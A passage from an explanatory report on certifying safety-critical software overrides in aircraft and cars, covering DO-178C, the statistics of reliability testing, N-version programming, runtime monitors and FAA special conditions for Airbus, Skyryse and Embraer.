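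Daniels calls the record surprising and says that no public data explain it. He cites a 2003 study by Andy German of software for the C-130J military transport, in which static analysis (examining code without running it) found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B. This is limited evidence against the levels, because level A adds only two objectives to level B's and many anomalies in code are harmless. Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams would verify the same open-source program to levels D, C, B and A, and compare the defects found with the effort spent. He worries that a company trying to cut costs could drop an activity that matters, because nobody knows which ones do.

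A catastrophic failure condition must be a hundred times rarer than a hazardous one, but the objectives for the software levels all concern correctness. Rushby notes that researchers have paid little attention to why more evidence of correctness should produce a lower failure rate, and he doubts that level A software achieves a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Critics conclude that the standards base assurance on the development process when they should base it on the software itself. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, argues that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal link between development methods and software quality, which also depends on how well people apply the methods. He was writing about IEC 61508, not DO-178C, but ISO 26262 also relies on lists of recommended methods. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper motivated by aerospace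 work, observes that developers and assessors accept software as safe enough because the team followed the process, although the evidence doesn't necessarily show quantitatively that the software is safe enough.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Academies report, recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about their software and provide evidence for each claim. For a stall-protection system, one claim might be that no single faulty sensor can push the nose down. An assessor could challenge that claim directly, whereas a completed list of 71 objectives may not include it.

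Defenders reply that critics expect DO-178C to cover what belongs in another standard. The safety assessment and ARP4754B are supposed to supply requirements that include everything needed for safety. Holloway and Graydon argue that if the requirements do include everything, software that meets them is also safe, and that some critics seem unaware that DO-178C depends on this division of work. The division also has practical advantages, since programmers are rarely experts in aerodynamics and a specialist in wing stalls may not be able to review code.

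Holloway and Graydon acknowledge weaknesses in this arrangement. They point out that no objective specifically calls for complete software requirements, and they question whether the two processes can stay separate as more of an aircraft's functions move into software.

The reply is fair to DO-178C, but it only moves the problem to ARP4754B. Rushby finds that essentially all recorded flight software failures come from flawed requirements, and Leveson says much the same of software accidents in general. Rushby suspects that the weak point is the handover, where one group's system requirements become another group's software requirements. For example, a stall expert may know that the 14-degree limit assumes a clean wing, but the programmer sees only the number.

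A newer approach, which the FAA has helped to develop, would make the handover part of what an applicant has to prove. Shankar and colleagues describe three "overarching properties" that developers must show: that they have captured the system's intent accurately, that the system is correct with respect to that intent, and that anything else it does is harmless. DO-178C already covers correctness in detail, and its search for untraceable code partly covers unintended behaviour. To show that the intent is accurate, the developers would have to defend the 14-degree limit itself, including on an iced wing, but they would still need to think of icing themselves.

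## Showing that the failure rate is met, or reducing what must be shown

Completing every objective in DO-178C, or every recommended method in ISO 26262, does not give a team a failure rate for its software. To measure one, the team has to run the finished program under realistic conditions and count its failures. At the failure rates hazard assessments set for overrides, this can take longer than any project lasts, so teams either add other kinds of evidence or change the design to reduce what they must show.

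### How long a failure-free test has to be

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below a target λ₀, the team needs a test that a program failing at λ₀ would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λ₀T) to 0.05 gives T = (ln 20)/λ₀, about 3/λ₀.

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and for that target T is 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

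Such a test also rejects good software. A program that exactly meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of passing. To have a 95 per cent chance, a program needs a true failure rate about 58 times lower than the target.

Some functions act only on demand, so engineers measure their failures per demand. If p is the chance of failing on one demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

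An override can fail by intervening wrongly, which is measured in failures per hour, or by not intervening when it should, which is measured in failures per demand. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the similar example of a household fuse, which has to let current flow continuously but break the circuit when the current is too high. An emergency brake must not interfere during hours of normal driving, but must stop the car on the rare occasions when this is necessary.

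| Claim about the emergency brake | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one wrongful stop in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| Fewer than one missed stop in 10,000 emergencies | 30,000 emergencies | 46,000 emergencies |

Neither test can replace the other. If each emergency lasts five seconds, 30,000 of them take only 42 hours, which is almost no evidence about a failure that is allowed once in 10 million hours. If a car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 hours, 30 million hours of ordinary driving contain only 3,000 emergencies, a tenth of the 30,000 required. The test for missed stops is much easier, because engineers can stage or simulate emergencies one after another, whereas a thousand test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need about ten years to complete 30 million hours.

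### When the software fails during the test

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case where the number of tests required was manageable. A utility wanted to show that the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and 4,603 successes in a row would give 99 per cent confidence that the software met this target. The utility proposed 5,000 tests. The target was modest because the reactor also had a simple secondary shutdown system that did not use software.

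If a demand fails, the team has to fix the fault and test again, because a regulator will not license software with a known fault. Repeating the original test may seem strict enough, but a team that can repeat it without limit will eventually pass, however poor the software. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the earlier results too:

| First failure occurs on demand number | Further failure-free demands required |
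|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

If the software fails early in the first test, the next test must be longer, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. After a late failure, most of the earlier evidence still counts. The rule assumes that the repair does not introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that this is optimistic, since a bad repair could make the software worse by any amount.

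### Why finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the test enough

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. The allowed rate, 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, is ten times stricter than the aviation limit, but testing 10,000 copies against the aviation limit would still take more than a decade.

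Fast simulation shortens testing only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could run one input every tenth of a second. At that rate, a system that receives ten inputs a second would still need 1.1 million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour would need 32 years, and one that receives an input every month would need 16 days. Fast simulation would therefore help much more with a reactor's shutdown system than with software that reads an aircraft's angle of attack many times a second.

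Teams can also try to predict the failure rate from how it falls as testers fix bugs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement to estimate the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. According to the curve, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs in the experiment would also have taken tens of thousands of years or more.

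These models run into diminishing returns because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No project would find such a fault by testing, but it would cause about 20 errors a year across 100,000 cars running around the clock.

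### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer can conclude from a test without any failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t). It therefore has an even chance of surviving another T hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving the next million hours is 0.1 per cent.

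An observer who already has good reasons to trust the software can predict a longer period without failure, but most of her confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failure, and is prepared to test it for 1,000 hours. The test adds so little that she essentially has to believe the software has that chance before she starts testing.

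A development method's good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence for the next one than it appears. If the method has produced ultra-reliable software in all of n projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the next project's software will not be ultra-reliable. The calculation also assumes that someone has confirmed the ten successes, which would have required the same impossible tests.

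### Whether separately written versions fail independently

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the computer compares their answers or takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A team could measure the failure rate of each version and calculate the rate of joint failures, without testing for thousands of years.

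*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the student experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson ran in the mid-1980s to test that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right result on 99 per cent of the tests.

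At least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given each version's failure rate, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees as well as when it is 180.

On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The published counts imply that two versions chosen at random both failed on about 13 in a million, so comparing a pair would leave at most about a fiftieth of a single version's failures undetected. A second version is therefore useful protection. But if the versions had failed independently, both would have failed on only about 0.4 inputs in a million, nearly 2,000 times fewer than a single version. A team that multiplied the two failure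 rates would have estimated a rate of joint failure 36 times too low.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson themselves set out the study's limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and other applications might give different results. Littlewood and Strigini offer a reason to expect dependent failures elsewhere. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, and a second version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams had no contact.

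Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the real figure is once in 10 million. A team that ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of never seeing a joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

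The question has become practical again because language models can now write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. This removes the old objection that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but it is still doubtful that the versions would fail independently. Versions from the same model, or from models trained on much the same code, could share more mistakes than the programs written by students at two universities.

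### Combining tests with prior confidence

Since a test has to build on earlier confidence, an assessor can use Bayesian methods to state that confidence openly and calculate what follows. Conservative versions require only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assume the worst about everything else. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one from 2013, by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, which combines a record of use or testing with evidence that the software has no faults.

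The idea can be shown with one number. An assessor believes with probability P that the software has no dangerous fault. If it has one, she doesn't know how often it causes a failure, so she uses whatever rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. If s is the chance of surviving one hour with that fault, the chance of a failure in the next t hours, after T clean hours, is

(1 − P)(sᵀ − sᵀ⁺ᵗ) / (P + (1 − P)sᵀ).

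The table gives the largest value this can take when P is 0.9 and compares it with the prediction of an observer who started with no opinion.

| Length of future use compared with the clean test | Chance of a failure, no prior opinion | Chance of a failure, 90% prior confidence in no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 50% | At most 2.6% |
| 10 times as long | 91% | At most 7.3% |
| 1,000 times as long | 99.9% | At most 9.9% |

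Before any testing, the assessor could only say that the chance of a failure was at most 10 per cent. A test without failures lowers this bound a great deal if the software will then be used for about as long as the test lasted. If a fleet will use the software for far longer than any test, the bound stays close to 10 per cent, and the safety case depends on how she justified her initial 90 per cent confidence that the software would not fail.

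#### Arguing that the software is probably perfect

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why it can still be worth arguing that software has no faults. A low failure rate gives less reassurance the more the software is used, whereas a program without faults never fails. They compared three systems, using an average number of flights or trips for each.

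| System | Uses over its life | Chance of no failure if it fails once in 10 million uses | Chance of no failure if it fails once in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, one plant | 60 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | Almost 0% | 5% |

If the makers of the car system could justify 90 per cent confidence that it had no dangerous fault, the chance of a lifetime without failure would be at least 90 per cent. An extremely low failure rate would give only a 5 per cent chance.

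Bertolino and Strigini consider such a claim plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for particular kinds of failure that a formal proof has excluded. Published defect rates suggest how simple a program must be. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that good practice leaves less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and that the best result he knew of was 0.04. Even at that rate, a program of 25,000 lines contains one defect on average. If defects are scattered at random, a program must be shorter than about 2,600 lines to have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Many defects are harmless, so the length limit would be higher if only dangerous ones were counted, but no estimate of this kind would cover the software that recognises obstacles in a camera image.

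The claim also doesn't indicate how bad the software is if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini point to the Space Shuttle, whose software was first delivered with a fault that had more than a 1 per cent chance of appearing each time the computers started. Realistic tests are therefore worth running even when they cannot show that the target is met, because they catch cases where the developers were badly overconfident. Even software that is perfect in this sense may have been built to the wrong requirements.

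Ladkin advises against claiming ultra-low failure rates, since nobody can demonstrate them. Following this advice would make many safety cases more honest, but regulators would then need another basis for deciding whether to let the product into service.

### Operating history under IEC 61508

A supplier may already have millions of hours of experience with a program. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives guidelines for using this history as evidence of integrity, with the same arithmetic as for a failure-free test. Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors told them that many developers want to enter the hours into the formula and read off a safety integrity level.

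They describe a typical client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours with an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function, which must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. The client has more than three times the 30 million hours required for 95 per cent confidence. But the formula applies only under strict conditions:

- The new application must present the same inputs, with the same frequencies, as the old one.
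- Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure.
- The software must behave the same way each time it receives the same input, regardless of what happened earlier.
- Nothing else in the surroundings may have affected the result.

Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate how easily a condition can fail. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally does in the new one, the record from the old application is worthless as a prediction, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

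The navigation software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4. It failed because the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to store. Emergency-braking software that worked in a saloon could likewise fail when a carmaker moves it to a van whose radar is mounted higher.

Almost no real history would meet the requirement for identical inputs exactly, so an assessor has to judge which differences matter and cannot determine this from the statistics. Protection functions that start afresh each time they are called come closest to meeting the conditions, because one demand cannot affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood also point out that IEC 61508 assigns a reliability requirement to the whole safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of it. They knew of very few cases where someone had demonstrated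 this share to an assessor's satisfaction.

### Estimating the failure rate of a neural network

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for neural networks, including those that decide when a car should brake. An authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions to which it applies. A tool called RoMA would then repeatedly add small random disturbances to an input, such as a camera image, and record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool averages the results over many inputs.

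The method is fast because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which lets it estimate the probability of an event from a modest number of samples, even if none of them contain that event. On a small collision-avoidance network of 300 neurons, the estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, where the exact method needed hours. The assumption is also the method's weak point, because a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples will contain almost nothing that far out, so they cannot show whether the normal distribution still fits there. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold.

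The result also covers less than a road test would. It measures how the network responds to small disturbances of known inputs, so it does not reflect its response to a type of obstacle missing from the sample, such as an overturned lorry.

### Capping the braking force

A designer can avoid much of this by making the failure less dangerous. In the earlier example of false braking, rated C3 for controllability and ASIL D overall, a lorry was 25 metres behind a car, both at 90 km/h. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the lorry can brake at only 6, the lorry driver has to react within half a second to avoid a collision, which almost nobody can do.

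The limiter in that example ended the braking after half a second. A designer could instead use one that caps automatic braking at 3 metres per second squared unless a second sensor confirms the obstacle. If the lorry driver reacts after t seconds, the gap closes by 1.5t² metres during the reaction and by another 1.5t² metres while the lorry slows to the car's speed. The total stays below 25 metres if t is less than 2.9. If trials show that at least 99 per cent of drivers react within that time, controllability improves to C1 and the rating for false braking by the main software falls from ASIL D to ASIL B. Severity stays at S3 because a lorry driver who never reacted would still hit the car at a relative speed of 44 km/h.

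As in the earlier example, the ASIL D requirement moves to the limiter and the second sensor it relies on. This is worthwhile because comparing a braking command with a cap is far simpler than recognising an obstacle.

It also shortens the tests, at least on paper. To show directly that false full braking occurs less than once in 100 million hours, the developers would need 300 million clean hours. With the limiter, they can show two weaker things:

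| What the developers show | Test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The main software demands full braking wrongly less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| The limiter lets through fewer than one in 1,000 of those demands | 3,000 demands |

Multiplying the two rates gives a rate of once in 100 million hours. A thousand cars could complete the first test in about five weeks, and a simulator could complete the second in a day. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing software that misses its target, so confidence is 95 per cent in each result alone and at least 90 per cent in both together.

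The multiplication is valid only if the 3,000 demands resemble the false alarms that the main software produces in operation. If its mistakes tend to occur in heavy spray, and spray also makes the second sensor report nonexistent obstacles, the limiter may let through far more than one in 1,000. Collecting 3,000 real false alarms at a rate of one per 100,000 hours would take 300 million hours, which is the test the developers were trying to avoid, so they have to construct the false alarms themselves and justify their choice.

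The limiter also needs a test at every start, because it could fail silently. Like the earlier limiter, it can block a necessary stop. A car travelling at 72 km/h that begins to brake 25 metres from a stationary vehicle can just stop in time at full braking force. If the second sensor misses the vehicle, the limiter keeps the braking force capped and the car hits the vehicle at 57 km/h. The developers therefore have to repeat the test for missed interventions with the limiter in place.

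### Paired computers and dissimilar channels

Airbus divides each flight control computer into a command channel, which moves the control surface, and a monitoring channel, which calculates the same command separately. If the two commands differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects and another takes over. Such a pair can detect a failed chip or a fault in one channel's program without anyone having to show that either channel is nearly perfect.

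Disconnecting is a solution only if there is something to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe an early example on the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If the programs continued to disagree, the system disconnected and the crew could land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

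A pair also fails more often than a single computer, because a fault in either channel disconnects both, and the comparison between them can itself go wrong. After the A330 near miss in Taipei, Taiwanese investigators found that the two channels in each of the three primary computors had been slightly out of sync. When the software switched to its rules for use on the ground, the rudder commands in the two channels differed by more than was allowed, and the computers disconnected one after another. Having three computers did not help because they all used the same comparison.

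How the channels combine determines which failure becomes rarer. The table assumes that each channel misses one emergency in 100, brakes wrongly in one misleading scene in 100, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Misleading scenes that cause braking |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
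| Two channels, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

The second row suits trains and reactors, because an unnecessary stop is usually safe. An override without a safe state needs something like the last row, which requires three channels. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the real improvement would be well below the figures in the table.

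Designers try to make joint failures rarer by making the channels differ. Airbus backs up its primary flight control computers with secondary ones that use different hardware and software. The channels differ less on Boeing's 777, where each primary flight computer runs one program on three types of processor, using three compilers. This protects against faults in a processor or a compiler but not against a mistake in the program. Channels that differ more give better protection. A target of one in 1,000 was acceptable for the software in Littlewood and Wright's reactor example because the secondary system used no software and so could not share its bugs.

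### Runtime monitors under ASTM F3269

A runtime monitor extends the idea of a limiter to a whole flight or journey. ASTM International, an American standards body, published F3269 in 2017 for drones and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how to use a function too complex to verify fully, such as one based on machine learning, by surrounding it with simpler parts. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a defined boundary. If it is, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a recovery function, which might level the aircraft or land it. Developers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires, and can verify the complex function less rigorously.

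The F-16's ground-collision system has the same structure, with the pilot in place of the complex function. Nobody can verify a pilot, so the engineers verified both the software that predicts the collision and the pull-up that avoids it.

Developers must show that recovery works from every condition in which the monitor might trigger it. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and can climb at up to 5 metres per second. The monitor checks the height ten times a second, and the recovery function takes two seconds to stop the climb. The drone can rise half a metre between checks and another 5 metres while it slows, so the monitor has to act at 114.5 metres. If a gust or a weak battery makes the recovery take three seconds, the drone crosses the limit even though the monitor worked correctly.

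Developers may be able to test a monitor this simple on every possible input, which would remove the need for statistics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that an ordinary 32-core computer could test a function on every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals within a day. There are about 134 million such combinations, and the three numbers could hold coarse measurements of height, climb rate and battery charge. If there are too many inputs to test, developers may still be able to test every one that should trigger the recovery. This would rule out missed interventions caused by the code, but Ashmore notes that they would also have to consider recoveries that begin when none is needed.

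A monitor depends on sensor data as much as the function it checks does. The stall protection on Lufthansa flight 1829 was in effect a monitor of the pilots, and it took over because two vanes had frozen. Developers of a monitor therefore have to look for a data source that does not fail together with the complex function's.

Monitors work best when they enforce a limit on something the vehicle can measure directly, such as height, speed, braking force or the time since braking began. Missing an obstacle and braking for one that isn't there are harder to catch, because no such measurement distinguishes a clear road from a blocked one. A monitor for either failure would have to recognise obstacles itself, and its developers would have to show that it does so reliably enough, which is what they had hoped to avoid showing for the main software.

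## Getting approval where existing rules do not fit

The American rules for large airliners require test pilots to stall the aircraft deliberately and show that it recovers safely. In normal operation, an Airbus's flight computers prevent this by stopping the nose from rising far enough to stall. Regulators wrote the rule assuming that a pilot who kept pulling back would eventually stall the aircraft, so the Airbus fails the test because of a feature meant to make it safer. Developers of such an override first have to persuade the authority to accept a different test.

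### How an authority fills a gap

In the United States, the process usually starts with an issue paper, in which the FAA and the applicant record an unclear point, their positions on it and the agency's eventual decision. EASA calls its equivalent a certification review item. An issue paper does not create a rule, but it can lead to any of the outcomes in the table. The examples in the table are invented.

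| Outcome | When the FAA uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition | A novel feature leaves the rules without an adequate standard | Software prevents the pilot from stalling |
| Equivalent safety finding | The design breaks the letter of a rule, but other features make up for it | A rule calls for a mechanical stop, and software with independent sensors does the same job |
| Exemption | The design does not comply, and the FAA accepts this in the public interest | A manufacturer gets two more years to add a warning |
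| Agreed means of compliance | The rule fits, but the usual way of showing compliance does not | A simulator replaces a flight test that would be too dangerous |

A special condition has the force of a regulation, but only for the design it names. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA has to set a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. Equivalence is harder to establish for an override than for most new features, because software that overrules the pilot may have no predecessor to compare it with, as a new type of fuel tank does.

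Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA appoints employees of the manufacturer to check some of the resulting evidence and decide on its behalf whether a design complies. A Boeing engineer may therefore decide that a Boeing aircraft meets a special condition written by the FAA. The special-condition procedure also depends on someone recognising that a feature is novel, and the applicant is usually the first to know.

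### Airbus's hard limits

The FAA has approved Airbus's hard limits through special conditions since it certified the A320 in the late 1980s. For the A350-900, it issued a separate document for each kind of protection. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on load factor describe a system that stops the pilot from exceeding the limit "inadvertently or intentionally". The limit must be at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended.

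On a conventional airliner, pilots can pull harder than this limit allows in an emergency and use some of the structure's reserve strength. The FAA acknowledged that some pilots had come to rely on that reserve to avoid a collision or recover from an upset, but it accepted the limit because the rules had never required manufacturers to make the reserve available.

FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on stall protection required Airbus to show, with and without ice, that no pilot manoeuvre stalls the aircraft and that the protection copes with gusts and wind shear. This demonstration replaces the deliberate stall. Test pilots also had to fly to higher angles of attack with the protection switched off or set to a higher limit, to show how the aircraft handles if the protection fails. The FAA also requires that the high-speed limiter not stop pilots from reaching speeds up to the overspeed warning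 in routine flight.

Another set, FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on general limiting requirements, applies to all the protections together:

- Each limit must take effect smoothly and must not prevent the pilot from changing the flight path, speed or attitude as needed.
- The aircraft must still respond to deliberate manoeuvres close to the limit.
- Two limits that act at the same time must not work against each other.
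- A failure, including a sensor failure, must not tighten a limit so far that the crew can no longer manoeuvre safely.

These conditions require limits that are generous, smooth and reliable, but not an off switch. The last item describes what went wrong on Lufthansa flight 1829. That A321 had a much older approval, but even the newer wording would help only if somebody thought to test with two frozen vanes.

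The item on changing the flight path is also hard to judge in advance. FAA (2024) issued a directive on two Embraer business jets, the EMB-545 and EMB-550, after a hard landing substantially damaged one of them. The damaged jet's angle-of-attack limiter had engaged during the final approach in unstable air and stayed engaged until touchdown. A limiter that correctly prevents a stall at that moment can also block the nose-up command the pilot needs for a soft landing.

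More than three decades after the A320, the FAA still handles such limits one model at a time. Its *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR, a recent long-range version, again call stall protection a "novel or unusual" feature. This approach lets the agency adjust its requirements to each aircraft, but a newcomer has to piece together what the FAA expects from documents addressed to Airbus.

### Skyryse's fly-by-wire helicopter

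Skyryse, an American company, wants to replace the mechanical controls of the Robinson R66, a light helicopter for five passengers, with a computer system called SkyOS. According to AVweb, the pilot would fly with a single control stick and touchscreens. The computers would have full authority over the rotors, and the pilot would have no mechanical link to bypass the computers.

In a conventional helicopter, the pilot can tell how much control is left from how close the stick and pedals are to their stops. A pilot hovering in a strong crosswind, for example, feels the pedal nearing its stop before the tail rotor runs out of thrust. With SkyOS, the stick could be near the centre while the tail rotor is almost at its limit. The existing rule on controllability, 14 CFR 27.143, does not mention the pilot's awareness of these limits because mechanical controls provided it automatically.

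FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), proposed on 28 August, would fill this gap by requiring the system to make the crew "suitably aware" whenever the controls approach the limits of their authority. "Suitable" means an appropriate balance between nuisance warnings and necessary ones. The proposal gives no figure for either, so Skyryse and the FAA would have to agree on that balance. For example, a light that comes on at 80 per cent of tail-rotor travel might be on for much of a windy day, while one set to 98 per cent might come on too late. The public could comment until 13 October.

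An earlier proposal, FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) of 21 April, deals with a rule dating from 1964. SkyOS would have to show the pilot which mode it is in, and its controls and displays would have to minimise confusion, including after a partial failure. According to the accompanying explanation, SkyOS would also display the commanded positions of the flight controls, but the text of the condition, which is the only part that would bind Skyryse, does not mention them.

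The FAA has already settled a third point. The old rules require a helicopter to resist changes of speed, so that the pilot has to hold the stick forward to keep flying faster. SkyOS instead holds the pitch attitude the pilot last commanded, and may not meet that requirement in all conditions. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), in force since 5 June, replace the requirement for a measurable slope of stick position against speed with one for "suitable longitudinal stability". Skyryse has to demonstrate this mainly by showing that the stick moves in the correct direction. Test pilots also assess their workload and the cues they receive.

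The Citizens Rulemaking Alliance asked the FAA to publish a summary of the technical basis and safety case, with test results and extracts from the failure analysis. The FAA refused because the information was proprietary. It added that the law does not require public comment on special conditions, since each applies to one applicant, although it had allowed 45 days for comments on this one. Skyryse has a legitimate interest in protecting its design, but without this evidence, outsiders cannot judge a condition that uses the word "suitable".

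The three conditions require information and good handling. None of them specifies whether the pilot may overrule the software, so that division of authority depends on Skyryse's design and the other rules.

### Embraer's automatic takeoff

On a normal takeoff, the pilot pulls the nose up at a calculated speed, an action called rotation. In Embraer's new system for the E195-E2 airliner, now called the Auto Takeoff System, software does this after the crew has advanced the thrust levers. It also controls pitch and bank in the initial climb. The pilots still steer along the runway, with some assistance, according to Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. Embraer expects the more consistent rotation to let airlines carry more from short runways.

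FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system* quotes an Embraer executive as saying that the system disengages if the pilot tries to rotate, so the pilot can take back control. It also disengages after a single failure, without significantly disturbing the flight path.

The gap concerns variation. Existing rules assume that pilots do not all rotate at exactly the right speed. A manufacturer has to show, for example, that rotating 5 knots early after an engine failure does not lengthen the takeoff beyond the published distance. That allowance describes human technique, whereas software varies because of sensor errors and tolerances. The FAA proposed new conditions on 27 October, which AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* summarises:

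| Situation | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| One engine fails | With the largest expected variation, the takeoff distance must not exceed the published figure |
| Both engines work | The system must not lengthen the takeoff distance by more than 1 per cent |
| Any takeoff | The system must not cause unsafe flight characteristics, even if the aircraft is out of trim |

One per cent of a 1,400-metre takeoff is 14 metres, which an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers in a fifth of a second.

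Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, adopted similar requirements in a resolution of 21 September. Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, says the resolution could also be used for other aircraft. Embraer announced on 30 November that ANAC had certified the system. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) notes that Embraer's press release was then the only account of the approval and gave no date for entry into service.

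The FAA has proposed its conditions, but there is no report that it has decided on them. Its comment period closed on 27 November, and three days later AVweb reported the Brazilian approval without mentioning an FAA decision. Final conditions would only specify what Embraer must demonstrate, and the company would still need American approval of the system itself.

These accounts give too little attention to the pilot taking over. Suppose an airline loads extra fuel because the software rotates the aircraft so precisely, and the pilot pulls back out of habit at the call of "rotate". The system disengages, and the pilot has to complete by hand a takeoff that the airline planned for the software. The reported conditions deal with variations in a working system, so the general rules on failures and handling would have to cover the switch to manual flight. A useful test would include pilots who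 cause that switch by accident.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

Nobody flagged MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as a novel function. At a Boeing meeting in June 2013, staff worried that presenting it as new would bring more certification work and more pilot training, according to minutes published by the House Transportation Committee. They proposed describing it outside the company as part of an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

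The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

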